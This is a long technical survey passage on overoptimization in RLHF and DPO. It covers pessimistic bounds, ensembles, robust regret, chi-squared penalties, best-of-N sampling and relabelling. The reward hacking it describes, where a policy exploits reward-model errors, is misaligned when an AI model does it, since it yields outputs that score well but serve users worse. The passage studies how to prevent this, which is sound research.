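The comparisons of A with B measure the weight of the helpful feature accurately, but the weight of the harmful feature depends on a single label. B wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted weight of the harmful feature is positive, so the model ranks A above D and the policy's regret is 1. Expected regret is therefore about 0.27 in large samples, and a larger n does not reduce it because the design adds only comparisons of A with B. Zhu and colleagues state a looser bound of 0.1, and their written proof uses n above 500.

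Their alternative keeps a set of plausible reward weights around the fitted ones and scores each policy by the lowest value that any weights in the set would give it. This comes to

L(π) = θ̂ · z − f · √( zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z )

Here θ̂ is the vector of fitted weights, z is the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector, and Σ measures how much each combination of features varies within the labelled pairs. The factor f is of order √(d/n) for d features. The penalty is large when the policy's average feature vector differs from the reference vector in a direction that few comparisons cover.

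If the reference vector is response C, D differs from it only in the helpful feature. After 10,000 comparisons, the weight of that feature is known to within about 0.04, so D's lower bound is about 0.06. A and B depend on the single label, so their lower bounds are negative, and C's is zero. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses D, the best response, even though none of the comparisons included it.

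In general, regret is at most of order √(d/n) · √( z*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ z* ), where z* is the comparator's z. A matching lower bound on regret shows that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The upper bound depends on the number of features rather than the number of policies because, once the set contains the true weights, the lower bound on value holds for every policy at once. However, the rate above omits a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward gap, since labels provide little information about the size of a gap when one response nearly always wins.

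The reference vector matters because labels determine only differences in reward, so the uncertainty of a value depends on what it is compared with. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data, which in their own example is B. With B as the reference, the data show only that A is slightly better, so the pessimistic policy would choose A or B and lose at least 1. This is consistent with the theorem, because its bound is useless when the data contain so little information about D relative to B. But a team has to choose the reference carefully, preferably a response or model that it would be content to keep using.

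Standard RLHF and DPO use no such margin, as *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out. The linear theory also does not carry over to neural reward models. When Zhu and colleagues let the reward be a nonlinear function of its parameters, their error bound keeps a term that does not shrink as n grows, and they leave removing it as an open problem.

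### Treatments that nobody has tried

Sometimes the data contain no examples of a treatment that officials are considering. *Policy Learning with New Treatments* (Higbee, 2023) studies an experiment in rural Kenya that offered households one of four prices, from 0 to 35,000 shillings, for a connection to the electricity grid. A government could also charge 2,500 or 20,000 shillings. If demand is a decreasing, convex function of price, the data put bounds on demand at those two prices but do not determine it exactly.

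A strict lower bound handles such treatments badly. Suppose an existing treatment is worth 0.5 and a new one is worth between 0.4 and 0.9. Ranking by the lower bound selects the existing treatment, which could lose 0.4, while choosing the new one could lose at most 0.1. Higbee therefore minimizes the largest possible regret, a criterion called minimax regret, which selects the new treatment here. If the new treatment's range were 0.1 to 0.6, the criterion would select the existing one. In the Kenyan application, the selected policy gives more than 97% of the population a price that the experiment never tested. As the sample grows, the policy's maximum regret approaches the lowest achievable level, at a rate of 1/√n if the effects of the tested treatments can be estimated that quickly.

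Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, put more weight on avoiding harm. They study a risk score that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on whom to release before trial. The score follows a fixed formula, so people with the same record always get the same recommendation, and overlap fails completely. The data show what happens where a new formula agrees with the existing one, but where they disagree, assumptions about how outcomes vary with a person's record give only a range of possible results. The method picks the formula with the best worst case, which limits the probability of doing worse than the existing formula.

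This method may change the existing policy very little. Using data on 1,891 cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score could safely classify more people as low risk if the assumed harm from a new violent crime was low enough. When the assumed harm was high, the method kept the existing score. For the overall bail recommendation, they found the data too noisy to justify any change.

For a language model, the existing formula corresponds to the current release. It is hard to find assumptions as credible as the assumption that demand falls as price rises. For example, it may be reasonable to assume that adding a factual error never improves an answer, but this doesn't apply to most differences between two texts.

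### Lower bounds from several reward models

A single neural reward model gives a score but no margin of error. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models, for instance with different random seeds, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from three rules that Coste and colleagues (2024) proposed for combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

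All three are related to one formula. Let p be the distribution of plausible rewards for a response, and suppose an adversary may replace it with a worse distribution Q at a cost of β · KL(Q ‖ p). The lowest reward the adversary can achieve, including that cost, is

−β · log E_p[ e^(−r/β) ]

This approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks toward zero. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL coefficient from training as β, which leaves one less number to tune, though they note the two need not be equal.

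Suppose that eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2.

| Rule | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Exact formula | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | −0.2 | −4.5 |
| Minimum | −2.0 | −2.0 |

At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives a score far below that of any of the ten models, because the scores are nothing like a normal distribution. Small ensembles also give noisy variance estimates, with a typical relative error of 71% for five models even when the scores are normal.

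With preference data, each reward model's scores for a prompt are determined only up to an added constant, which complicates taking the minimum across models. Suppose one model scores two responses 0 and 1, and another scores them 5 and 4. The models disagree about which response is better, but the minimum scores are 0 and 1, so the second model has no effect. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt gives both responses a minimum of −0.5, which correctly makes them tie. The choice of reference vector in the linear theory raises the same issue.

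Ensemble rules also penalize each response separately, whereas the theory requires a lower bound only on a policy's average reward. If the errors on 10,000 prompts are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.001, but a rule that subtracts two standard deviations from each response's reward lowers the average reward by 0.2. The penalty is appropriate only if the errors are all in the same direction, as they may be when the reward model overrates a particular style.

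Pessimism can help without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that, for a linear reward with normally distributed features, a suitable pessimistic choice among the N responses can strictly improve on best-of-N sampling.

### Robust value and robust regret

Other methods replace the ensemble with the set of all reward functions within a fixed distance of the fitted one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares two ways of using such a set. Robust value optimization maximizes a policy's worst-case reward, while robust regret optimization, like Higbee's method, minimizes its worst-case regret.

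Let the true rewards for a prompt differ from the scores by at most δ in total across all responses. The worst case for a policy's value takes δ away from its most likely response, so the robust value is

E_π[ r̂ ] − δ · (largest response probability)

The worst case for regret instead adds δ to a response that the policy gives too rarely. The largest possible regret is

δ + max over a of [ r̂(a) − δ · π(a) ] − E_π[ r̂ ]

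For three responses with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0 and a δ of 0.5, the robust value policy gives the top two responses with probability 0.5 each. The robust regret policy gives them with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Wang and colleagues prove that the robust regret policy has at least as high a true reward as the robust value policy whenever the scores rank the responses correctly. That condition excludes the most worrying cases, in which the top-scoring response exploits the reward model and putting more probability on it lowers the true reward.

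The regret bounds suggest that robust regret has a more general advantage over robust value. The bound for robust value depends on how poorly the data cover the comparator policy. The bound for robust regret depends on how much the comparator and its plausible rivals differ in how often they give poorly covered responses. Errors on responses they give equally often cancel, so this bound can be much smaller, although it is not guaranteed to be.

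The experiments trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on HH-RLHF prompts with no KL penalty. A larger reward model, which agreed with the training reward model on 85.7% of pairs, supplied the "true" reward. The table shows the highest true reward each method reached during training and the training score at that point. Both are gains over the starting model, averaged over five runs. The full version of robust regret spreads its correction over several responses and raises δ as the policy moves away from the starting model.

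| Method | Highest true reward | Training score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Robust regret, simple version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Robust value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The full method did best, but the simple version did worse than ordinary PPO and GRPO, so robust regret alone does not explain the gain. Wang and colleagues also used the larger reward model to set the initial δ and tune other settings, and without it they could not tell when the true reward peaks. A team using the method in practice would have to rely on human judgments instead of that model.

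The poor result for robust value is a warning about one kind of pessimism. It uses the same δ whether a response resembles thousands of labelled responses or none, so the method cannot favor well-tested responses and can only spread probability across many. In theory, as δ grows, even the robust regret policy approaches a uniform distribution over all possible texts, nearly all of which are gibberish. In practice, the algorithm avoids this by comparing only responses that the current policy has generated. The margins in the lower bounds of Jin and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues instead widen only where data are scarce, and this experiment did not test those bounds.

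Distributional robustness can also mean robustness to a change in the population. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* tests its worst-case value on simulated data based on the GAIN job-training programme, with different counties for training and testing. The robust rules did better than standard ones when the counties differed and about as well when they did not. The equivalent in RLHF would protect against a change in users' prompts, but not against errors in the reward model.

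### If the margin is wrong, or the caution is misplaced

If the lower bound L(π̂) exceeds the chosen policy's true value V(π̂) by η, the regret bound grows by at most η. But choosing the policy with the highest L tends to favor policies whose margins, the amounts subtracted from their estimated values, are too small. Pessimism therefore helps only if errors in the margin are harder to exploit than errors in the estimate.

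There are good reasons to doubt this for neural reward models. Ensemble members usually learn from the same labels and often start from the same pretrained network. If labellers favour long answers, five reward models will all score long answers higher, and the ensemble's estimated uncertainty will be low. Hahami and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensemble members can share failure modes and that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the members are few or too similar. They add that Bradley-Terry training worsens calibration, because it reduces a 51% preference and a 99% preference to the same label. They recommend recording how confident each preference is and training with a loss that preserves this information.

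A team can test its margins on data it already has. For instance, it can train the ensemble without the longest responses, then check whether the margins widen on those responses and contain the gaps that their labels imply. Passing this test is weak evidence that the margins are reliable for a style that no labelled response has, but failing it would be a good reason not to rely on the ensemble.

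Pessimism can also block real improvements. If the response with four labels does average 0.75, choosing the well-tested one lowers the average by 0.15. Jin and colleagues found that large penalties did harm when coverage of the best treatments was intermittent, and that small ones worked better. Their lower bound shows that no method can avoid the loss from poor coverage in the worst case, but a developer may care more about typical cases.

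A Bayesian would replace the margin with a prior. If the prior for each response counts as much as 20 labels averaging 0.5, then three good ratings out of four give an estimate of 0.54, and the response at 0.60 still ranks higher. With a uniform prior the estimate is 0.67, and the response with four labels ranks higher. This approach can accept a risky but promising response that a lower bound would reject, but the result depends on the prior. Higbee points out that for treatments with no data, the prior has a substantial influence even in large samples.

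## Choosing the penalty on departure from the reference model

Pessimism requires a reliable margin of error for every policy, which neural reward models do not provide. Standard RLHF subtracts a KL penalty instead, although some recent recipes reportedly use none. If that penalty were always at least as large as the error in a policy's estimated value, the penalized score would be a lower bound on true value, and the regret guarantee for pessimism would apply. But KL can stay small while the possible error becomes large. A penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, C(π) − 1, grows fast enough to cover that error.

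### How far a response's probability can rise

The best policy under a KL penalty reweights responses by e^(r̂/β), so if the scores for a prompt span a range R, a response can become up to e^(R/β) times as likely. Huang and colleagues show that adding a chi-squared term lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. Their combined penalty is

β · [ (C(π) − 1)/2 + KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

The table gives the probability ratio for a rare response that scores 1 above every other response.

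| β | KL penalty | Combined penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 8.8 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 18 |

Suppose the reference model gives that response with probability one in a billion, and its score is wrong. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty lets the response's probability rise to 0.33, while the combined penalty limits it to about two in 100 million.

### Why the chi-squared penalty works as a margin

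Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-squared error on the reference model's responses. By the transfer inequality, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most ε√C(π). If π̂ maximizes the estimated value minus β · C(π), the usual decomposition gives

V(π′) − V(π̂) ≤ [ ε√C(π′) + β · C(π′) ] + [ ε√C(π̂) − β · C(π̂) ]

The right bracket cannot exceed ε²/(4β) for any value of C(π̂), because the penalty eventually outgrows the square root. Setting β = ε/(2√C(π′)) makes the whole bound equal to 2ε√C(π′). This is twice the margin of error at the comparator, the same bound the team would get by ranking policies by an explicit lower bound. If ε is 0.1 and C(π′) is 4, then β is 0.025 and regret is at most 0.4.

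A KL penalty gives no such limit. The earlier policy gives the one-in-a-billion response a tenth of the time, so if the reward model overrates that response by 1, the policy's estimated value is too high by 0.1. At β = 0.05 the KL penalty is 0.05 × 1.7, or 0.085, which is smaller than the error, so the penalized score is still too high. With the same β, the penalty β · C(π) would be about 500,000.

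### Changing one function in DPO

DPO expresses differences in reward through β log w, where w is the probability ratio. Huang and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for their combined penalty and call the resulting method χPO. It replaces the logarithm with

φ(w) = w + log w

and maximizes

Σ log σ( clip[ β · φ(w(x, a⁺)) − β · φ(w(x, a⁻)) ] )

where the clipping keeps each difference between −2R and 2R. Raising a ratio from 1 to 100 increases log w by 4.6 but φ(w) by 103.6, so χPO can explain a large difference in reward with a much smaller change in probability. The KL part stays in the penalty for a technical reason. A pure chi-squared penalty can set a response's probability to exactly zero, and the ratio then no longer determines the reward. The proof works with any positive weight on the KL part, up to the weight of 1 used here.

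The theorem for χPO assumes that the reference model wrote both responses in each pair, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that true rewards lie between 0 and R. The policy class must contain the best policy for the true reward under the combined penalty. No policy in the class may imply a reward difference between two responses larger than some limit S. With a suitable β, regret against a comparator π′ is then at most of order

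S · e^(2R) · √( C(π′) · log|Π| / n )

The regret guarantee needs only single-policy coverage. The suitable penalty β depends on the coverage coefficient C(π′) of the comparator policy π′, which a team may not know. A β chosen without knowing C(π′) still gives a guarantee against every comparator simultaneously, but the bound then contains C(π′) instead of its square root.

The theorem is more useful for its form than for the numerical bound it gives, because log|Π| is so large for a language model. Earlier bounds that count policies have the same problem. The limit on the ratios also restricts what training can achieve. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, no response can become more than about 20 times as likely as it is under the reference model. Roughly, the policy can concentrate on the best twentieth of what the reference model writes, but it cannot adopt a style that the reference model almost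 never uses, even if that style is better.

Huang and colleagues also analyse ordinary RLHF with a chi-squared penalty, which keeps the separate reward model and an optimizer such as PPO. They replace the ratio in the penalty with π/(π_ref + ηπ), where η is a small constant, so that one very large ratio cannot dominate the average. The bound for this version does not contain S, and its term for labelled pairs contains log|R| instead of log|Π|, where |R| is the number of candidate reward models. The size of the policy class appears only in a term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled prompts grows.

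### An untested response with a high score

Huang and colleagues compare the penalties on one prompt with four responses. The table uses their example with 1,000 labelled pairs and β = 0.05.

| Response | Reference model | True reward | Fitted reward | KL policy | Combined-penalty policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.3% | 99.5% |
| Rare, excellent | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
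| Rare, worthless | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| Common, worthless | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | almost 0 | 0.03% |

The only candidate reward functions are the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the two rare responses. With 1,000 pairs, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The two functions then fit equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

No method could reliably find the excellent response from such data. But the safe response is in about half the labelled positions, so a good method should do at least as well as always giving it. Against that baseline, the policy with the KL penalty has a regret of 0.48 and the policy with the combined penalty has a regret of 0.003, although both use the same wrong reward function.

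A larger β would help the KL policy here. At β = 0.145, close to the best choice, its regret falls to 0.03, still about ten times as high as with the combined penalty at β = 0.05. To show that a larger β does not solve the problem in general, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which the safe response is only slightly better than the rest. A large β then leaves too much probability on the worse responses. With probability at least 6%, regret is at least 1/16 if β is below 1/(2 log n), and at least log 2/(16 log n) if it is above. The second bound is 0.006 for 1,000 pairs and 0.003 for a million, so halving it requires squaring the number of labels. With χPO, regret on the same problem shrinks like 1/√n.

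### Summarizing Reddit posts

In an experiment on TL;DR, Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO and separately with χPO. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with a baseline. The table gives the win rates, averaged over three runs, after one, two or four passes through the data.

| β | Passes | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
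| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the standard setting, with β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is within measurement error. Bad settings do much less harm to χPO. With β = 0.005, DPO's summaries almost always lose, while χPO's win rate stays slightly above 50%. χPO still overoptimizes to some extent, and its win rate drops eight points with four passes at β = 0.05. It also stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same β, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty overall. A comparison at equal KL would better show how much.

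### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Another remedy keeps DPO and adds a term that rewards the policy for imitating good responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, motivate this with an example of three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the second response has probability zero, regardless of how the policy divides the remaining probability between the other two. DPO may therefore give the first and third responses a probability of 0.5 each, for an average reward of 0.5, which is lower than the reference model's 0.675. Adding the log-probability of the preferred response to the objective removes the ambiguity, and the policy always gives the first response.

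The theory behind the extra term is pessimistic. An adversary picks a reward function that fits the labels well but gives the policy a low value, and the learner picks the policy that does best against this adversary. Liu and colleagues prove that regret then depends on how well the data cover the comparator, and shrinks like 1/√n. To get a practical algorithm, they swap the order so that the adversary moves first. The swapped problem simplifies to DPO's loss plus a supervised loss. In experiments on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, the combined loss did better than DPO alone on standard benchmarks.

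The swap is valid if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Neural networks do not form a convex class, and the four-response example shows what can go wrong. Its two candidate reward functions lead to policies that differ only in which rare response they favour. The reference model gives both rare responses equally often, so the supervised term is the same for both policies and cannot break the tie. Huang and colleagues prove that the regret bounds from the two-prompt version apply to DPO with any amount of supervised loss.

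If the class also contained the average of the two reward functions, which gives each rare response a reward of 0.5, the adversary would choose it. The resulting policy would give the safe response 99.8% of the time, with almost no regret. The counterexample therefore shows that the published guarantee depends on a property that language models lack, not that the supervised loss is useless in practice.

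### Reward errors with heavy tails

Some errors are so extreme that a policy can exploit them while keeping its KL divergence from the reference model very small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study scores with heavy tails, meaning that the share of responses scoring above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

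Suppose that, for every t above 1, a share 1/t³ of the reference model's responses score above t. A policy gives these extreme responses slightly more often, raising their share to 10/t, and otherwise behaves like the reference model.

| Threshold t | New share above t | Gain in average score | KL, in nats | C(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

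If the extreme scores are all errors, the policy scores far higher than the reference model but is no better. The last column shows why a chi-squared penalty prevents this. When scores have finite variance, as they do here, the gain in average score is at most √(C(π) − 1) standard deviations, so a large gain requires a large penalty.

If the reward model's errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward is light-tailed but unbounded, then reducing the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. For example, it fails if the reward model overrates long answers and length is related to quality.

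They then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored only about 1.9 above average, and the Llama model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is good evidence against heavy tails in that reward model, but the tests measured its scores rather than its errors, and newer models could differ. Bounding the scores prevents unlimited gains at vanishing KL, though a bounded score can still be wrong, as in the four-response example.

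### Preferences without a reward

All the guarantees so far assume that a reward explains the labels. If preferences can form cycles, there may be no best response. A common alternative is to target the minimax winner, the policy with the highest win rate against its toughest opponent. If the class allows mixtures of responses, no other policy in it beats the minimax winner more than half the time.

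Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for this target. They construct two problems in which some minimax winner never has a probability ratio above 2. Even so, any algorithm, with any number of labels, fails on at least one of them, in the sense that on average some opponent beats its policy at least 53% of the time. Knowing that a policy is unbeaten requires knowing how it does against its strongest opponents, and the data may not contain their responses. An iterative version of χPO has a guarantee under an intermediate condition, which requires that for any policy, some well-covered opponent does nearly as well against it as the strongest opponent does.

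The result does not rule out guarantees about the win rate against one fixed opponent, such as the reference model.

### When the penalized value is the goal

The case against KL assumes that the developer cares only about true reward. But the developer may also want the policy to stay close to the reference model to preserve variety in its responses or skills that the reward does not measure. The natural goal is then the true reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is the amount of true reward the developer would give up to reduce the divergence by one nat.

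For this goal the KL policy has a remarkable property. Let π*_β be the best policy for the true reward under the KL penalty. The penalized regret of any policy π̂ is exactly β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*_β). If π̂ is the best policy for a fitted reward whose error is small relative to β, this is approximately

(1/(2β)) · (variance of the reward error under π̂)

Penalized regret scales with the square of the reward model's error, so halving the error cuts regret by a factor of four. The squared error shrinks like 1/n, so penalized regret does too, whereas ordinary regret shrinks like 1/√n.

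Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove this fast rate for policies that use the fitted model itself instead of a lower bound on it. Reaching a penalized regret of ρ takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ². Their proof uses the fact that, for rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate for the best policy has probability ratios to the reference model between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β). The reference model therefore covers all of them to some degree. Even when preferences can form cycles, they obtain the fast rate with single-policy coverage. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the KL penalty also applies to opponents and keeps them within the same limits.

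The drawback is that those limits can be large. The online regret bound by Wu and colleagues for general preferences contains the factor e^(1/β), which grows from 2.7 at β = 1 to 485 million at β = 0.05. The fitted reward in the four-response example shows the effect on both goals.

| β | Regret in true reward against the safe response | Regret in penalized value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.0006 |
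| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

At β = 1, the KL policy gives the safe response only 62% of the time. This is poor if the team cares only about reward, but nearly optimal if it also values closeness to the reference model as much as β = 1 implies. At β = 0.05, the policy fails by either standard because 1,000 labels are far too few for the fast rate to help.

Pessimism can also save a great deal of data in problems with several steps, even when KL is part of the goal. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) studies Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, for problems with a small number of states and actions. Without pessimism, the paper's algorithm achieves the fast rate, but its data requirement contains a factor of e^(H(H+1)/β) for H steps, which is about 10^13 for five steps at β = 1. Adding a pessimistic correction removes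 this factor and keeps the fast rate.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling limits departure from the reference model without any explicit penalty. A response can be returned only if it is among the N candidates, and the chance of that is at most N times its reference probability. No ratio can exceed N, however wrong the reward model is. When the scores have no ties, the two divergences have simple formulas:

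KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

C(π) = N²/(2N − 1)

For N = 64, the KL is 3.2 nats and the coverage coefficient C(π) is 32. A policy trained with a KL penalty could have the same KL but a coverage coefficient in the millions.

The first regret analysis of the method is by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. For rewards between 0 and 1, once N is large enough relative to the comparator's coverage coefficient, they bound regret by a quantity of order

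C(π′) · log(1/ε) / N + ε√N

As N grows, the first term falls because the candidates are more likely to include a response as good as the comparator's, and the second rises because they are also more likely to include one that the reward model overrates. With ε = 0.01 and C(π′) = 2, and ignoring constants, the sum reaches its minimum of 0.18 at about N = 150. It rises to 0.33 at N = 1,000 and about 1 at N = 10,000.

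Even the best N leaves a regret of order ε^(2/3) in the worst case, while a better method can achieve ε√C(π′). For the same ε these are 0.046 and 0.014. Best-of-N comes close to the better rate if the comparator's largest probability ratio is small, instead of just the average. Huang and colleagues reach it without that condition by applying a chi-squared penalty when the model answers a prompt:

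1. Sample N responses and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which max(r̂ − λ, 0)/β averages 1 over these responses.
3. Sample new responses and accept each with a probability proportional to max(r̂ − λ, 0), returning the first one accepted.

In the new method, N only has to be large enough, and β controls the departure from the reference model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the new method's accuracy levelled off.

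The best method also depends on how regret is measured. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure it by the win rate against the reference model. Under this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than the best alternative. Win rate ignores the size of a win, so the examples that hurt best-of-N, which rely on rare responses with enormous rewards, matter much less. Sriraman and Block also point out that tuned best-of-N mostly matched or beat the chi-squared method in the earlier experiments, in quality or in computation.

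Large N remains risky under their measure. The relevant term in the bound is N · q · log(1/q), where q is the share of response pairs that the reward model misranks. If q is 10%, this term exceeds 1 from N = 5 onward, ignoring constants, so the bound is of little use for typical reward models. They propose drawing many responses and returning a random one from the top 1/M. With M = 64 and 6,400 candidates, the system picks at random from the best 100. Drawing more candidates makes the cutoff more accurate without raising the limit on the probability ratios much above 64.

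A very large N also brings little benefit. *From Curiosity to Caution* shows that if true rewards are normally distributed, even perfect selection improves on the average response by at most √(2 log N) standard deviations. This limit is 2.9 for N = 64 and only 4.3 for N = 10,000.

### Setting β

A team should first decide whether staying close to the reference model is part of its goal. If it is, the team should set the penalty weight β by how much it values closeness relative to reward, and tuning β for the highest true reward would change the goal. If only true reward matters, β protects against errors in the reward model and should shrink as that model improves.

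β is measured in units of reward, so a value copied from another run means little. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. With a KL penalty, keeping every probability ratio below B requires β of at least R/log B. For B = 100, that is 0.22 if the scores for a prompt span a range of 1, and 2.2 if they span 10. This is sufficient for safety but often stricter than necessary, because few responses may come near the limit.

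With the penalty β · C(π), the proof suggests β = ε/(2√C(π′)), where ε is the reward error and C(π′) is the comparator's coverage coefficient. If ε is 0.1, this gives a β of 0.025 for a comparator with a coverage coefficient of 4, and 0.009 for best-of-64 sampling. These values are starting points, since ε is hard to measure. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the ideal β from the data.

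Several observations suggest that β is too small:

- The share of responses with large probability ratios keeps growing while the score rises.
- A handful of responses with extreme scores account for most of the gain in average score.
- Under DPO, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data fall. In the four-response example, the safe response drops from 50% to 4% because probability moves to a response that nobody labelled.
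- The win rate drops sharply with another pass through the data or a slightly smaller β.

None of these is conclusive, because a policy that has found better responses can also move probability away from the labelled ones. Still, they are reasons to have people rate new responses before training further.

If β is too large, the policy barely differs from the reference model and misses easy improvements. Best-of-4 sampling from the reference model is a simple baseline, with a KL divergence from that model of at most 0.64 nats. If people prefer its responses to the trained policy's, and the trained policy's KL divergence is below 0.64 nats, the team can probably use a smaller β.

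## Collecting new labels and testing the finished policy

Researchers use "online" to mean two different things. In PPO or GRPO, the policy generates new responses during training and the existing reward model scores them, which adds no information about true reward. Iterative RLHF adds such information by having people compare some of the new responses, and then refits the reward model to their labels.

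*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* bases this point on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that no computation on a dataset can add information about an unknown quantity. The reward model is computed from the labels, so its scores on a million new responses contain no information about true reward beyond what was in the labels. The paper also proves that RLHF and DPO have the same solution, regardless of coverage, if optimization is exact and the reward models and policies can represent the same reward functions.

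### What unlabelled samples can do

New responses can show how far the policy has moved, even without labels. DPO computes its probability ratios only on labelled responses, so it does not detect probability moving elsewhere. Suppose the reference model splits its probability between two responses and never gives a third, and β is 0.1. If the rewards implied by a DPO policy are 0.01 too low for both covered responses, each gets only e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of the probability it should have, and the third response gets the other 10%. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, because the reference model gives the third response zero probability. The error does not show up in the labels because it is the same for both covered responses.

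Song and colleagues use this construction to prove that DPO needs the strongest coverage condition, which limits the probability ratio to at most B for every possible policy. Without that limit, a DPO policy can have a small reward error on the data and still have a penalized value of minus infinity. When the condition holds, the policy's regret is at most of order B times the root-mean-squared reward error.

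RLHF with a separate reward model samples from the policy and penalizes divergence from the reference policy in those samples, so B only has to limit the ratios of policies within a KL ball. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, which sets the ball's radius. This requirement is weaker, but the limit can still be too large to be useful. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the radius is 40 nats, and ratios can reach e^40, or about 2 × 10^17.

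Song and colleagues then developed hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps DPO's loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own unlabelled responses. They compared it to DPO on TL;DR summaries with Pythia models and on general chat with Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% |
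| KL divergence, same model | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| TL;DR win rate, 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| KL divergence, same model | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

Before either kind of training, the Llama model scored 26.0% on AlpacaEval and 8.10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. HyPO therefore avoided the drop on MT-Bench that DPO caused, and it used no more labels than DPO. However, its win rate on TL;DR was still below PPO's, and part of its advantage over DPO may come simply from a stronger penalty.

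### How new labels restore coverage

In the earlier example, the reference model gives a certain response one time in a billion, and the trained policy gives it one time in ten. A thousand new responses from the policy will therefore include about 100 copies of it. If the reward model scores it 1 higher than a typical response, it should win 73% of comparisons. If it is actually no better, it will win about half of 100 comparisons, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. We can therefore detect the error with 100 labels on the policy's copies of this response, while a million labels on the reference model's responses would almost certainly not include it.

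One round of relabelling could go as follows:

1. Draw prompts that resemble deployed use.
2. For each prompt, sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference model. Record the probability of each response under both models.
3. Have people compare the two responses, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which.
4. Refit the reward model to all the labels collected so far.
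5. Train the policy again, starting from the reference model.
6. Sample from the new policy and check how many of its responses were rare under every model that supplied labelled responses. If many were, run another round.

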